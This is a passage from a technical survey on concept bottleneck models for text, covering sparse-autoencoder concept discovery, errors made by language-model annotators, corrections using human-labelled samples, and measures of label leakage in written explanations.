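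One pass through the autoencoder gives every feature's value for a text, so only the selected features need language-model calls. The name may fit the feature badly, however, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text matches the name. For a target Y between 0 and 1, define separation as S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|, and S(Ẑ) likewise. Then

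|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)}

Precision is the share of texts matching the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that match the name. Suppose the feature separates the target by 0.30, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.85, and the feature and the name each apply to about 5% of texts. The limit is 0.15/0.95 ≈ 0.16, so the named concept separates the target by at least 0.14. If precision were 0.70, the limit would be 0.32, which is more than the feature's 0.30, so the inequality would no longer guarantee that the name predicts anything.

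Movva and colleagues tested the method on headline clicks, Yelp ratings and the party of speakers in Congress. Of 60 named concepts, 45 were statistically significant predictors of the target, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. "Mentions plans to return to the restaurant" predicts a high Yelp rating, but it nearly restates the rating. A more surprising finding is that "asks a question directly to the reader" predicts fewer clicks on a headline.

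The selection step is easy to change because the features exist before selection. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes selection depend on other variables that the researcher specifies. For example, a feature may have to predict party among speeches on the same policy area. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an autoencoder trained on an outside corpus and formally tests many features at once. Formal testing matters because some of several thousand candidates will predict any target by chance.

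Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoder features are especially good for discovering unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones. This suggests building a bottleneck by using the features to find candidate concepts, then having an annotator score the named concepts directly.

### Adding concepts until little is left to explain

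None of these methods directly determines how long the list should be. CT-CBM, the method of Bhan and colleagues mentioned earlier, builds a stopping rule into the search. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ranking candidates by their importance to the network's activations and adding them until there is a plateau in a residual branch, a side channel that helps gauge what the concepts leave out. A plateau doesn't establish that the list is complete, because it can also occur when the pool of candidates lacks the missing concept or the branch can't learn it.

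Stammer and colleagues' own system, AnyBottle, measures what is missing by comparison with an opaque teacher, a classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen language model. The candidates are tens of thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder for the same language model. In each round, the system fits the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the features selected so far. It takes the texts with the largest remaining errors R, finds tokens that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck, and shortlists features active on those tokens. It then adds the feature with the highest score:

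sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists feature j's values on all the training texts. In the restaurant example, with the true labels standing in for the teacher's outputs, "calls a dish delicious" scores 0.01 and "complains about the service" scores 1.38. The search stops when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or several rounds bring no improvement. Only then does the system name the features.

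The two text tasks were AG News and PubMed-20k, in which a model identifies the role of each sentence in a medical abstract. The comparison model was a linear classifier on all the active features. Name quality is the correlation between a feature's actual values and the values a language model predicts from the feature's description.

| Task and model | Features | Balanced accuracy | Name quality |
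|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all active features | 31,477 | 90.4% | 0.33 |
| AG News, AnyBottle | 94 | 90.4% | 0.47 |
| PubMed-20k, all active features | 25,893 | 73.6% | 0.45 |
| PubMed-20k, AnyBottle | 100 | 76.0% | 0.53 |

About 100 features can therefore replace more than 25,000 while keeping accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the teacher's. The names describe the features only loosely, since a correlation of 0.5 means that a description accounts for about a quarter of the variation in its feature. The prediction uses the feature, not the description. Stammer and colleagues did not compare AnyBottle with Text Bottleneck Models or CB-LLM on text. CB-LLM scores higher on AG News (94.5%), but it fine-tunes its encoder, while AnyBottle keeps its encoder frozen.

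The method also inherits the teacher's faults. In one test, the teacher was a small language model that classified PubMed sentences without training on the task, with an accuracy of about 28%. AnyBottle reached 43.8% with 23 features, while a classifier on all the active features reached 70.9%, so the pool contained useful features that the teacher's outputs did not help AnyBottle find. The bottleneck will also reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on, although Stammer and colleagues reasonably point out that a person can check 100 features for shortcuts more easily than 30,000.

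### When different vocabularies predict equally well

Each of Zhong and colleagues' news articles is in English, French, German or Spanish, so a readout of 1 + 2 × Spanish gives every article the same logit as 3 − 2 × English − 2 × French − 2 × German. No amount of data from these four languages could show which readout is the true one. A preference for short lists selects the first, but only because it is easier to read. Zhong and colleagues therefore ask the method for only as many attributes as are linearly independent.

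Experiments with planted concepts avoid part of the problem because the researchers know which concepts produced the labels, though they still have to decide what counts as finding one. Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and simulated an outcome from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. The language model had no prior information about the outcome. BC-LLM recovered the concepts better than the other methods, and with 400 notes it predicted the outcome as well as a model that was given the five true concepts.

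A learned concept counted as correct if its scores correlated with those of a true concept at above 0.5 in absolute value. Feng and colleagues confirmed by hand that all such pairs were closely related, but under this rule "smokes now" can match "has ever smoked". The same system treats two questions as different enough to propose both if their answers agree less than 95% of the time. Even with 800 notes, the sampled models contained several versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues rightly regard this as the correct result, since the notes gave little basis for choosing between them, but it also makes the theorem's assumption of a clear winner doubtful in this case.

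Other planted tests compare the texts picked out by the learned concepts with those picked out by the planted ones. Movva and colleagues labelled encyclopedia articles and bills as positive if they belonged to any of a few common topics, then checked whether HypotheSAEs could find those topics. It beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1. The topics don't overlap, which makes the true set unusually easy to define. When Zhong and colleagues grouped encyclopedia entries, the planted topics "animal" and "plant" both best matched the same learned description, "a specific species of plant or animal", with F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.68. The method failed to recover the two concepts separately, though a reader might well prefer the merged one.

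Real outcomes come with no planted list of concepts, so researchers can at most recover a group of concepts that are interchangeable as predictors on the available texts. To choose among them, researchers need texts where the concepts differ. For restaurant ratings, they can create such texts by editing reviews and collecting new ratings, as in CEBaB. They can't do this for hospital readmission, because editing a note doesn't change what happened to the patient. "Smokes now" and "has ever smoked" may therefore remain interchangeable until someone uses the model in a clinic where many patients have quit.

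## Whether a concept score measures the concept it names

Suppose a model reads a restaurant review and predicts that the reviewer doesn't recommend the place, with the largest negative contribution coming from the concept "complains about the price". The usual argument for believing this explanation has three premises.

1. The readout is linear, so each concept's contribution is exactly its weight times its score.
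2. The scores come from the text.
3. Each score tracks the property in its name.

If all three are true, then the reviewer does complain about the price, and the complaint lowered the logit by the stated amount.

The first premise holds by design, provided that the weights are fixed. In some models with a linear formula, they aren't. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, compute the score for class i as

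ŷᵢ = Σⱼ ŵᵢⱼĉⱼ + b̂ᵢ

where ĉⱼ is the score for concept j, and neural networks choose the weights ŵ and the bias b̂ separately for each text. The networks work from concept embeddings, which can hold much more than the scores do. The sum is still exact, but a reader can't tell why price had a large weight in one review and a small one in the next. The bias can even produce a positive prediction when every concept score is zero.

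For the argument to work, the second premise must mean that the annotator's score depends only on the text. It is trivially true that the annotator reads the text, but the score could also depend on the wording of the prompt or on what the annotator learned about a restaurant in training. Even if the score depends only on the text, the third premise can fail, because the annotator may respond to the reviewer's tone instead of the price. No architecture guarantees either premise, so both need testing for each annotator and concept.

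The explanation also combines the claim that the score is right about the text with the claim that the model used the score, and these need different evidence. For example, the model may use a price score that actually tracks anger, or an accurate price score may have a weight of zero and so not affect the output.

Agreement with human labels supports only the claim that a score measures the concept it names. If deleting a concept changes the prediction, that is evidence only that the prediction depends on the concept score. In a Text Bottleneck Model, the readout's only input is the annotator's answers, so this dependence needs hardly any testing, but whether the scores measure the named concepts depends entirely on the annotator.

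### How a language model gets a score wrong

These invented reviews show five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Review | Question | A reader's answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the outcome first | "Lovely noodles, kind staff. They close for good tonight, so don't plan a visit." | Praises the food? | Yes | No, to match "doesn't recommend" |
| Halo | "Cold soup, rude waiter, never again. We paid $30 each." | Complains about the price? | No | Yes |
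| Sensitivity to wording or order | "The service was fine, I suppose." | Is the service good, bad or neither? | Neither, or mildly good | Changes when the options swap places |
| Poor calibration | "You should see the bill." | Complains about the price? | Hard to say | Yes, with a probability of 0.99 |
| Outside knowledge | "Anniversary dinner at the Ritz. The soufflé was perfect." | Says the restaurant is expensive? | No | Yes |

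An annotator that infers the outcome first usually makes the same mistakes as one with a halo effect, because unhappy reviewers rarely recommend a restaurant. The noodle review is an exception. Its tone is warm, so an annotator with a halo effect would still answer correctly, while one that started from the recommendation would not. Leaving the prediction task out of the prompt should make the annotator less likely to infer the outcome first, although it may guess the task from the questions.

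In a halo effect, an overall judgment influences judgments of separate attributes. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found something similar when GPT-4 scored several attributes in the same prompt. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The paper attributes this to anchoring, in which a score already in the prompt biases the next one towards it. If so, asking about each concept in a separate call would help, but it would cost more. Answering ten questions in one call, as BC-LLM does, may make the scores less independent.

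Tone can also mislead an annotator directly. According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), language models associate negative words with low ratings, which works well for ordinary product and restaurant reviews. When a review's wording is more negative than its overall verdict, the models give ratings that are too low. Instructing them to weigh the verdict against the wording can reduce this error.

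In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), changing the definition of a type of bias shifted the ratings of four language models more than it shifted human ratings in almost every category. This isn't necessarily a fault, since ratings arguably should change with the definition, and the human raters may have relied on their own idea of bias. But it does mean that two bottlenecks can use the same concept name and measure different things, so a concept's score should come with its full definition.

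An annotator's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. A single review can't show miscalibration, because even a well-calibrated annotator is sometimes confident and wrong. Miscalibration matters most for soft scores, where an ambiguous remark about the bill with a probability of 0.99 counts as much as an explicit complaint.

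*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) provides evidence that outside knowledge influences a language model's assessments of business models. Adding a sentence that named Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points, whereas the control sentence named an unknown person. The prompt did not describe either man's reputation.

### Comparing scores with people and with other models

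The most common test of a concept score is whether it agrees with human labels. De Santis and colleagues took concept scores directly from Mixtral, an open language model, and compared them with human labels for restaurant reviews, drug reviews and Italian comments. On some of these datasets, Mixtral's scores were more accurate than those of bottlenecks trained on all the available human labels.

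High agreement can partly reflect easy examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for language-model classifiers of "ambition" and "envy", but only on texts that human annotators had labelled with confidence. Some checks are very small. In *CURE* (2025), seven people rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's concept labels, using ten labels from each of two datasets. The average ratings were 4.31 out of 5 for Yelp reviews and 3.81 for IMDB reviews.

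Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran a much broader comparison. They took one yes/no concept from each of 14 political science studies and sampled 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students labelled the texts independently, using the same written instructions. Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both people and models.

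These results suggest that a model that disagrees with a human label isn't always wrong. They call for some caution because the three students were Nakamura and colleagues themselves, and GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was also one of the models tested. The main results did hold for three studies with their original, more detailed instructions. A larger limitation for concept bottlenecks is that good average agreement can hide errors in the same direction. If both people and models tend to see complaints about price in angry reviews that contain none, they will agree on the wrong label.

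Comparing the annotator's labels with another model's is a check that needs no human labels. When two annotators give different answers to a yes/no question, at most one can be right, unless the question is ambiguous. *The signal is the ceiling* cites an analysis of fourteen published studies in which agreement between pairs of language models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.118 among three models given identical prompts. Llama marked nearly every answer as meeting two of the criteria, while Olmo and Qwen did so less often.

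Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that newer models agree more, but a designer who replaces the annotator should still refit the readout. Refitting can adjust the predictions for a stricter annotator, but a score for "complains about the price" may then mean something different to a person reading it.

### Changing one thing at a time

Minimal edits test a score more directly. When a CEBaB editor changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", the food score should change and the scores for service, ambiance and noise should stay the same. For each concept, we can then measure how often the annotator's score changes when it should, and how often it changes when only another concept did. A halo effect increases the second rate. Overall accuracy can hide this problem because bad food and bad service often occur together in ordinary reviews.

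An edit can also change something that should affect none of the scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for the halo effect that asks a model to assess one attribute of an asset before and after adding praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed the stated source of identical research proposals. The label shifted overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the true source had no detectable effect. Scores for novelty and excitement rose while scores for feasibility fell, so a general good or bad impression can't fully explain the shifts.

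The same approach can reveal whether a score depends on the class. An evaluator scores a text with the class hidden, with the correct class, and with a false class, and any difference must come from the class. CB-LLM's correction step would necessarily fail this test because it uses the class to decide which scores to set to zero.

A further test replaces the concept names with irrelevant ones, and its clearest results come from images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tried this on VLG-CBM, a system that labels each image using only the concepts listed for its class. After random text replaced every name, the system could still make correct predictions from one or two concepts, because each meaningless name still belonged to a class. CB-LLM's correction links concepts to classes in a similar way, so replacing its concept names might well leave its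 accuracy intact too.

Accuracy can survive for a purely algebraic reason too. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine image models in which a linear layer W_c turns an embedding h into concept scores and a linear readout W_f turns the scores into a prediction. The two layers combine into one:

W_f(W_c h) = (W_f W_c)h = Wh

If the concept layer preserves enough of the embedding, the readout can undo W_c and reproduce an ordinary linear classifier W, so the concept names don't affect accuracy. Models whose concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law classified photographs into 100 classes with more than 85% accuracy.

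Tapli and colleagues solve this by putting a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder, so that the layers no longer combine. They say this forces predictions to pass through the concepts. Predictions do have to pass through the concept scores, but that doesn't ensure the scores measure the concepts they are named after. A Text Bottleneck Model avoids the problem of combining layers because its scores are answers to questions. If every question were about Roman law, nearly all the answers for restaurant reviews would be "no", and the model should be only about as accurate as always guessing the more common outcome.

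The test is therefore much better at exposing a bad bottleneck than at confirming a good one. If accuracy doesn't fall, it doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. A fall in accuracy shows that the names affect the scores, but the scores could still be wrong in ways that happen to help the prediction.

### How wrong scores distort a coefficient

Suppose that complaints about price are unrelated to whether reviewers recommend a restaurant. Of 1,000 invented reviews, half recommend the restaurant, and 100 in each half complain about price. The annotator shows a halo effect, meaning that a review's overall verdict influences how it labels price complaints. It misses 25 complaints in the favourable reviews and wrongly marks 80 of the unfavourable ones as complaining about price.

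| | Recommend | Don't recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 500 | 500 |
| True complaints about the price | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints the annotator records | 75 | 180 |

The annotator answers the price question correctly for 89.5% of the reviews. With the true answers, a logistic model gives the question a coefficient of 0 and predicts no better than chance. With the annotator's answers, the coefficient is −1.16, so a price complaint appears to cut the odds of a recommendation by more than two thirds, and accuracy rises to 60.5%. The annotator's answers predict better than the true ones because they contain information about the reviewer's general mood.

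This coefficient accurately describes the model, which lowers its prediction by 1.16 when the price score is 1, but it is a false description of what matters to reviewers.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for leakage. It orders the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the outcome, weakest first. It then trains one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on their predicted scores. If the second classifier does better, the predicted scores contain information that the concepts don't. The test requires true labels, and a dataset with enough of those may not need an automatic annotator.

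Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* to show that the pattern of annotation errors can matter more than their number. In the simulation, an annotator decides whether patients' notes mention a side effect, and a regression then estimates a drug's effect, whose true coefficient is 1.

| Annotator's errors | Annotator's accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
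| Mostly missed side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

They found a similar problem in real data from a trial of a reading programme. Human graders' scores for the children's essays gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, gave only a modest estimate of the effect, and the estimate closest to the human graders' came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

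*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such distortions. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. It compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Regressions on GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%.

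These rates depend partly on the method. Baumann and colleagues count a change from just below the significance threshold to just above it as an error, and mistakes were most common near the threshold, though many occurred far from it. The models are also older than those in Nakamura and colleagues' comparison, and larger models did better than small ones. Ambiguous texts are unlikely to explain all the errors, because the study removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, although many of its tasks had only one annotator.

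In both studies, the language model's label is the outcome of the regression, whereas in a bottleneck it is a predictor. This makes no difference with one yes/no concept and one yes/no outcome, because the odds ratio is the same in both directions. But with several overlapping concepts, an error in one score can also change the coefficients of the others, so the rates Baumann and colleagues report don't apply directly.

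### Correcting with a human-labelled sample

If people label a random sample of the texts, their labels can correct the results for the whole collection. Baumann and colleagues test a method of this kind called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces each automatic label Ŷ with

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ)

where R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, Y is the person's label, and π is the probability of checking a text. The individual values can look odd, but their average is right even if the annotator is badly biased, provided that π is known and never zero.

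In the price example, suppose people check a fifth of the reviews. On average, they find 16 of the 80 false complaints and 5 of the 25 missed complaints. Each error they find counts five times, so the corrected totals are 180 − 80 = 100 and 75 + 25 = 100, and the coefficient returns to 0.

The estimate is still uncertain because it depends on which reviews people happen to check. The difference between the two groups' complaint rates would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.7 with the 200 human labels alone. So the automatic labels help, but not as much as one might expect from a thousand labels.

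Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives to the expected rate but could raise the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing human and automatic labels without a correction. Researchers mainly concerned with avoiding false discoveries may be better off with a small, carefully labelled sample.

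Another limitation for a bottleneck is that the correction leaves the scores unchanged, and the annotator will keep recording false complaints about price in new reviews. If the readout uses the corrected coefficient of 0, it ignores those scores, and its accuracy falls from 60.5% to 50%. The original coefficient is therefore better for predicting from this flawed annotator's scores, even though the corrected one describes the reviews more accurately.

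Human labels can also improve the scores themselves. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to extend expert labels to images with similar embeddings and estimate how uncertain each result is. Labels for as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate and better calibrated concepts than a vision-language model alone. The same approach might work with text embeddings, although negation would probably cause errors here too.

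### Conformal guarantees for concept labels

Conformal methods use a calibration set to choose a threshold that limits the average error on new examples. Li and Huai (2026) apply a conformal method to images in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and an object detector searches each image for the concepts listed for the image's true class. The system keeps every concept whose confidence is at least the threshold, 1 − λ.

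Three losses describe the set of concepts it keeps. They are high if the concepts are not similar enough to the image relative to those of other classes, if they leave out much of the class's list, or if they are too alike. For each loss k, the user chooses a limit αₖ, and the system finds the smallest λ for which the average loss on N calibration images satisfies

average loss ≤ αₖ − (1 − αₖ)/N

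With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 calibration images, the average has to be at most 0.1992. The system then uses the largest of the three values of λ. Li and Huai prove that each expected loss on a new image is at most αₖ for any data distribution, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when all of them are drawn at random from the same collection.

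The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because none of the losses measures whether a label is correct. Adding a concept to the set can never increase any of them, even if the concept is absent from the image. The search for the smallest λ and the detector's confidence keep false concepts out, but the theorem doesn't cover how well they do this. Li and Huai also check the limits on the same calibration images that set the threshold, so the rule almost guarantees the result. Their model was 75.5% accurate on the bird photographs, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM, so the filtering did little harm to prediction and may have improved it.

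A guarantee about correctness would need human concept labels in the calibration set. For the question about price, the annotator could answer "yes", "no" or "either", and the loss would be 1 whenever its answer excluded the human label. With 500 labelled reviews and an error limit of 10%, the rule would allow at most 49 such errors in calibration. On new reviews from the same source, the answers would then include the human label at least 90% of the time on average. The annotator could still be wrong on nearly every sarcastic review, as long as sarcasm is rare, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the new reviews were of hotels instead of restaurants.

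## Predicting the answer from a written explanation

A fixed concept list omits whatever its designer didn't think of, but a written explanation can mention anything in the input. In the strictest version, one model writes an explanation e and a second predicts the label y from e alone, so there is no side channel from the input x. But identifying one of three labels takes less than two bits of information, so a single word of the explanation can reveal the label, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

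### The first pipelines

Much of the early work used *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset in which crowd workers explained the labels in SNLI. SNLI contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The label is "entailment" if the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), "contradiction" if it rules the second out, and "neutral" if it does neither.

Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write explanations and another to predict the label from the explanation. The best version of this pipeline was 81.7% accurate, compared with 84.0% for a network that predicted the label directly. A joint model, which predicted a label and then wrote an explanation for it, also reached 84.0%. The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs, giving partial credit. The pipeline's explanations were 64% correct, while the joint model's were 35%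 correct, even counting only the pairs it had labelled correctly.

Camburu and colleagues conclude that a correct label from the pipeline is more likely to have the right reasons behind it. That seems fair as a comparison with the joint model. But the pipeline's labels were right about 82% of the time and its explanations only 64%, so the second network must often have predicted the right label from a wrong or incomplete explanation.

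*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) applied a looser version to multiple-choice questions. Its system, CAGE, gave the classifier the question as well as the generated explanation, so the text was not a strict bottleneck. Accuracy was 72%, but it would have been 90% if the generated explanations had contained everything in the human ones. People who saw only a generated explanation picked the right answer 42% of the time. The human explanations, a dataset called CoS-E, became the other common test for this kind of model.

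In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) doubted that writing an explanation before predicting the label makes the explanation faithful. A network that has to explain the correct label must first work out the label, much like an annotator that infers the outcome before scoring the concepts. The human explanations in e-SNLI also tend to follow different templates for different labels. The second network, which predicts the label from the explanation, then only has to recognise the template, so the explanation is effectively post-hoc.

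NILE therefore generates three explanations for each pair, one in favour of each label, using a separately fine-tuned GPT-2 model for each label. A RoBERTa network scores them and chooses the label with the highest score. One version receives only the explanations, while the main version also receives the two original sentences. The main version can take a shortcut by detecting that an explanation is the entailment type, then scoring it only on whether the pair is an entailment, regardless of the explanation's content. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar add training examples in which a pair's own explanation must score higher than explanations of the same type taken from other pairs. They acknowledge that other shortcuts could remain.

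### Three explanations that lead to the same label

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the answer instead of supporting it. Suppose the premise is "A waiter carries plates across a crowded terrace" and the hypothesis is "The terrace is empty". A trained predictor could reach the correct label, contradiction, from each of these invented explanations.

| Explanation | How it reveals the label |
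|---|---|
| "A waiter crossing a crowded terrace contradicts the terrace being empty." | Restates the pair and names the relation |
| "It can either be a waiter or a plate." | Uses a sentence pattern associated with contradictions |
| "A crowded terrace has people on it, so it isn't empty." | Gives a reason why both sentences can't be true |

The pattern in the second row occurs in real explanations. Camburu and colleagues found that workers often wrote "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradictions and "Just because [premise]" for neutral pairs. They detected such templates in 11% of the explanations and had workers replace them. Their network still predicted the label from human explanations alone with 96.8% accuracy.

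That accuracy figure can't show whether the network relied on reasons or on patterns of wording, because training rewards it only for predicting the right label. The nonsense about the waiter and the plate counts as much as the real reason. Accuracy could be just as high if the first model always ended its explanations with one of three arbitrary words, one for each label.

An explanation can be good even if a predictor that sees only the explanation has low accuracy. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader who has the sentences can easily use this explanation, but a predictor without them has to guess between implication and contradiction.

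### Measuring what an explanation adds

Researchers have tried to separate useful content from leakage by comparing predictions made with different information. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use a simulator, a model that stands in for a person trying to predict another model's output. For example i, let sᵢ be 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Let tᵢ be the same for the input alone, and kᵢ the same for the explanation alone. An explanation with kᵢ = 1 counts as leaking. The score, LAS, is

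LAS = ½ · mean(sᵢ − tᵢ where kᵢ = 1) + ½ · mean(sᵢ − tᵢ where kᵢ = 0)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Among those 80, the simulator predicts 60 outputs correctly from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 0.25. Among the other 20, it predicts 12 correctly from the input alone and 11 with the explanation, a change of −0.05. The average gain over all 100 is 0.19, but LAS is 0.10 because the 20 explanations that don't leak count for half the score.

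On this measure, human explanations improved the simulator's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. Explanations from a model that, like CAGE, wrote an explanation before choosing an answer improved it by 0.6 and 3.8 points. Those from a model that, like NILE, wrote one explanation for each possible answer improved it by 6.7 and 10.3 points.

LAS defines leakage broadly, so both the template and the genuine reason about the terrace would leak. Hase and colleagues say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, and they estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. But at 97%, the 3% that don't leak determine half of the score, and the score is undefined if every explanation leaks.

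The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Three of the researchers did its task on 600 examples and found 428 leaking explanations, 87 of which the simulator had missed. Their LAS scores for single examples correlated only 0.29 with the simulator's. Asking people to rate explanations may not be safer. In a separate test with crowd workers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

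Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation r with a vacuous one, v, which merely combines the input and the label into a statement. For a pair in SNLI, v might be a paraphrase of "premise contradicts hypothesis", with the two sentences filled in. They train one network to predict the label from v and another to predict it from r and v together, and compute

REV = log p(y | r, v) − log p(y | v)

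A score of zero means that the explanation adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means that the explanation makes the label less likely.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead try to make the evaluator ignore leaky wording. Their method has three stages.

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words that most influence its predictions across the dataset count as leaks, on the assumption that such a model can learn shortcuts but not reasoning.
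2. A T5 model rewrites those words as if each possible label were correct, leaving the rest of the explanation alone.
3. An evaluator learns to predict the true label from the input x and every version of the explanation. A penalty pushes it towards features that predict equally well in all versions, which excludes the rewritten words.

A baseline network learns to predict the label from the input alone, and the score is

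RORA = log p_evaluator(y | x, r) − log p_baseline(y | x)

These illustrative probabilities show how REV and RORA might score the three explanations of the terrace pair. The probability of "contradiction" is 0.90 given the vacuous statement alone and 0.60 given the pair of sentences alone.

| Explanation | Probability in REV | REV | Probability in RORA | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
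| "Either … or" pattern | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reason | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

REV correctly gives the restatement a low score, but it scores the pattern slightly higher than the reason, since both make the label more certain. Neither score can be large, because the vacuous statement already nearly determines the label. Something like this may have happened on e-SNLI, where human explanations averaged a REV score of only 0.08, compared with 0.79 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to explanations that follow templates, which could also contribute.

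Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a dataset of questions answered "True" or "False", such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation for each question is a list of relevant facts. The columns use different scales, so values should only be compared within a column.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
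| Relevant facts, then the answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question restated as a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV scores a bare "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" highest and the facts lowest. LAS scores the restated question above the facts. Only RORA gives the facts a high score whether or not the answer is stated after them. REV does better on ECQA, where the candidate answers differ from question to question. It gives human explanations 0.284 and the bare answer −0.010, while LAS still ranks the bare answer first.

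RORA's scores for individual explanations also correlated better with human judgments (0.36) than REV's did (0.05). That correlation is still modest, and RORA could score explanations too low or too high. If "isn't" appears mostly in explanations of contradictions, the first stage may treat it as a leak and discount part of the real reason about the terrace. A leak too subtle for the small model to detect would remain, and the larger evaluator might count it as reasoning.

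All three measures can give false explanations high scores. Chen and colleagues scored explanations that GPT-3 and LaMDA had written before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3's explanations averaged 0.92 and LaMDA's 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. The explanations supported the models' right and wrong answers about equally well.

### Pipelines against joint models

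The strongest evidence against early pipelines is a comparison by Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They built pipelines and joint models from T5-Base, a more capable network than Camburu and colleagues had used, and tested them on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. The first row of accuracies is calculated from differences they report.

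| Information used to predict the label | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Pipeline's explanation only | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Joint model's explanation only | 90.5% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| Human explanation only | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Input and human explanation | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |

The pipeline loses about two percentage points on e-SNLI but about 16 on the commonsense questions. Much of the latter loss comes from poor generated explanations, since human ones lead to far higher accuracy. But human explanations also leave out information that the question supplies. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Without the question,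 the predictor's input doesn't show that the answer should be a purpose. The loss is small on e-SNLI because Camburu and colleagues asked workers for explanations that made sense on their own.

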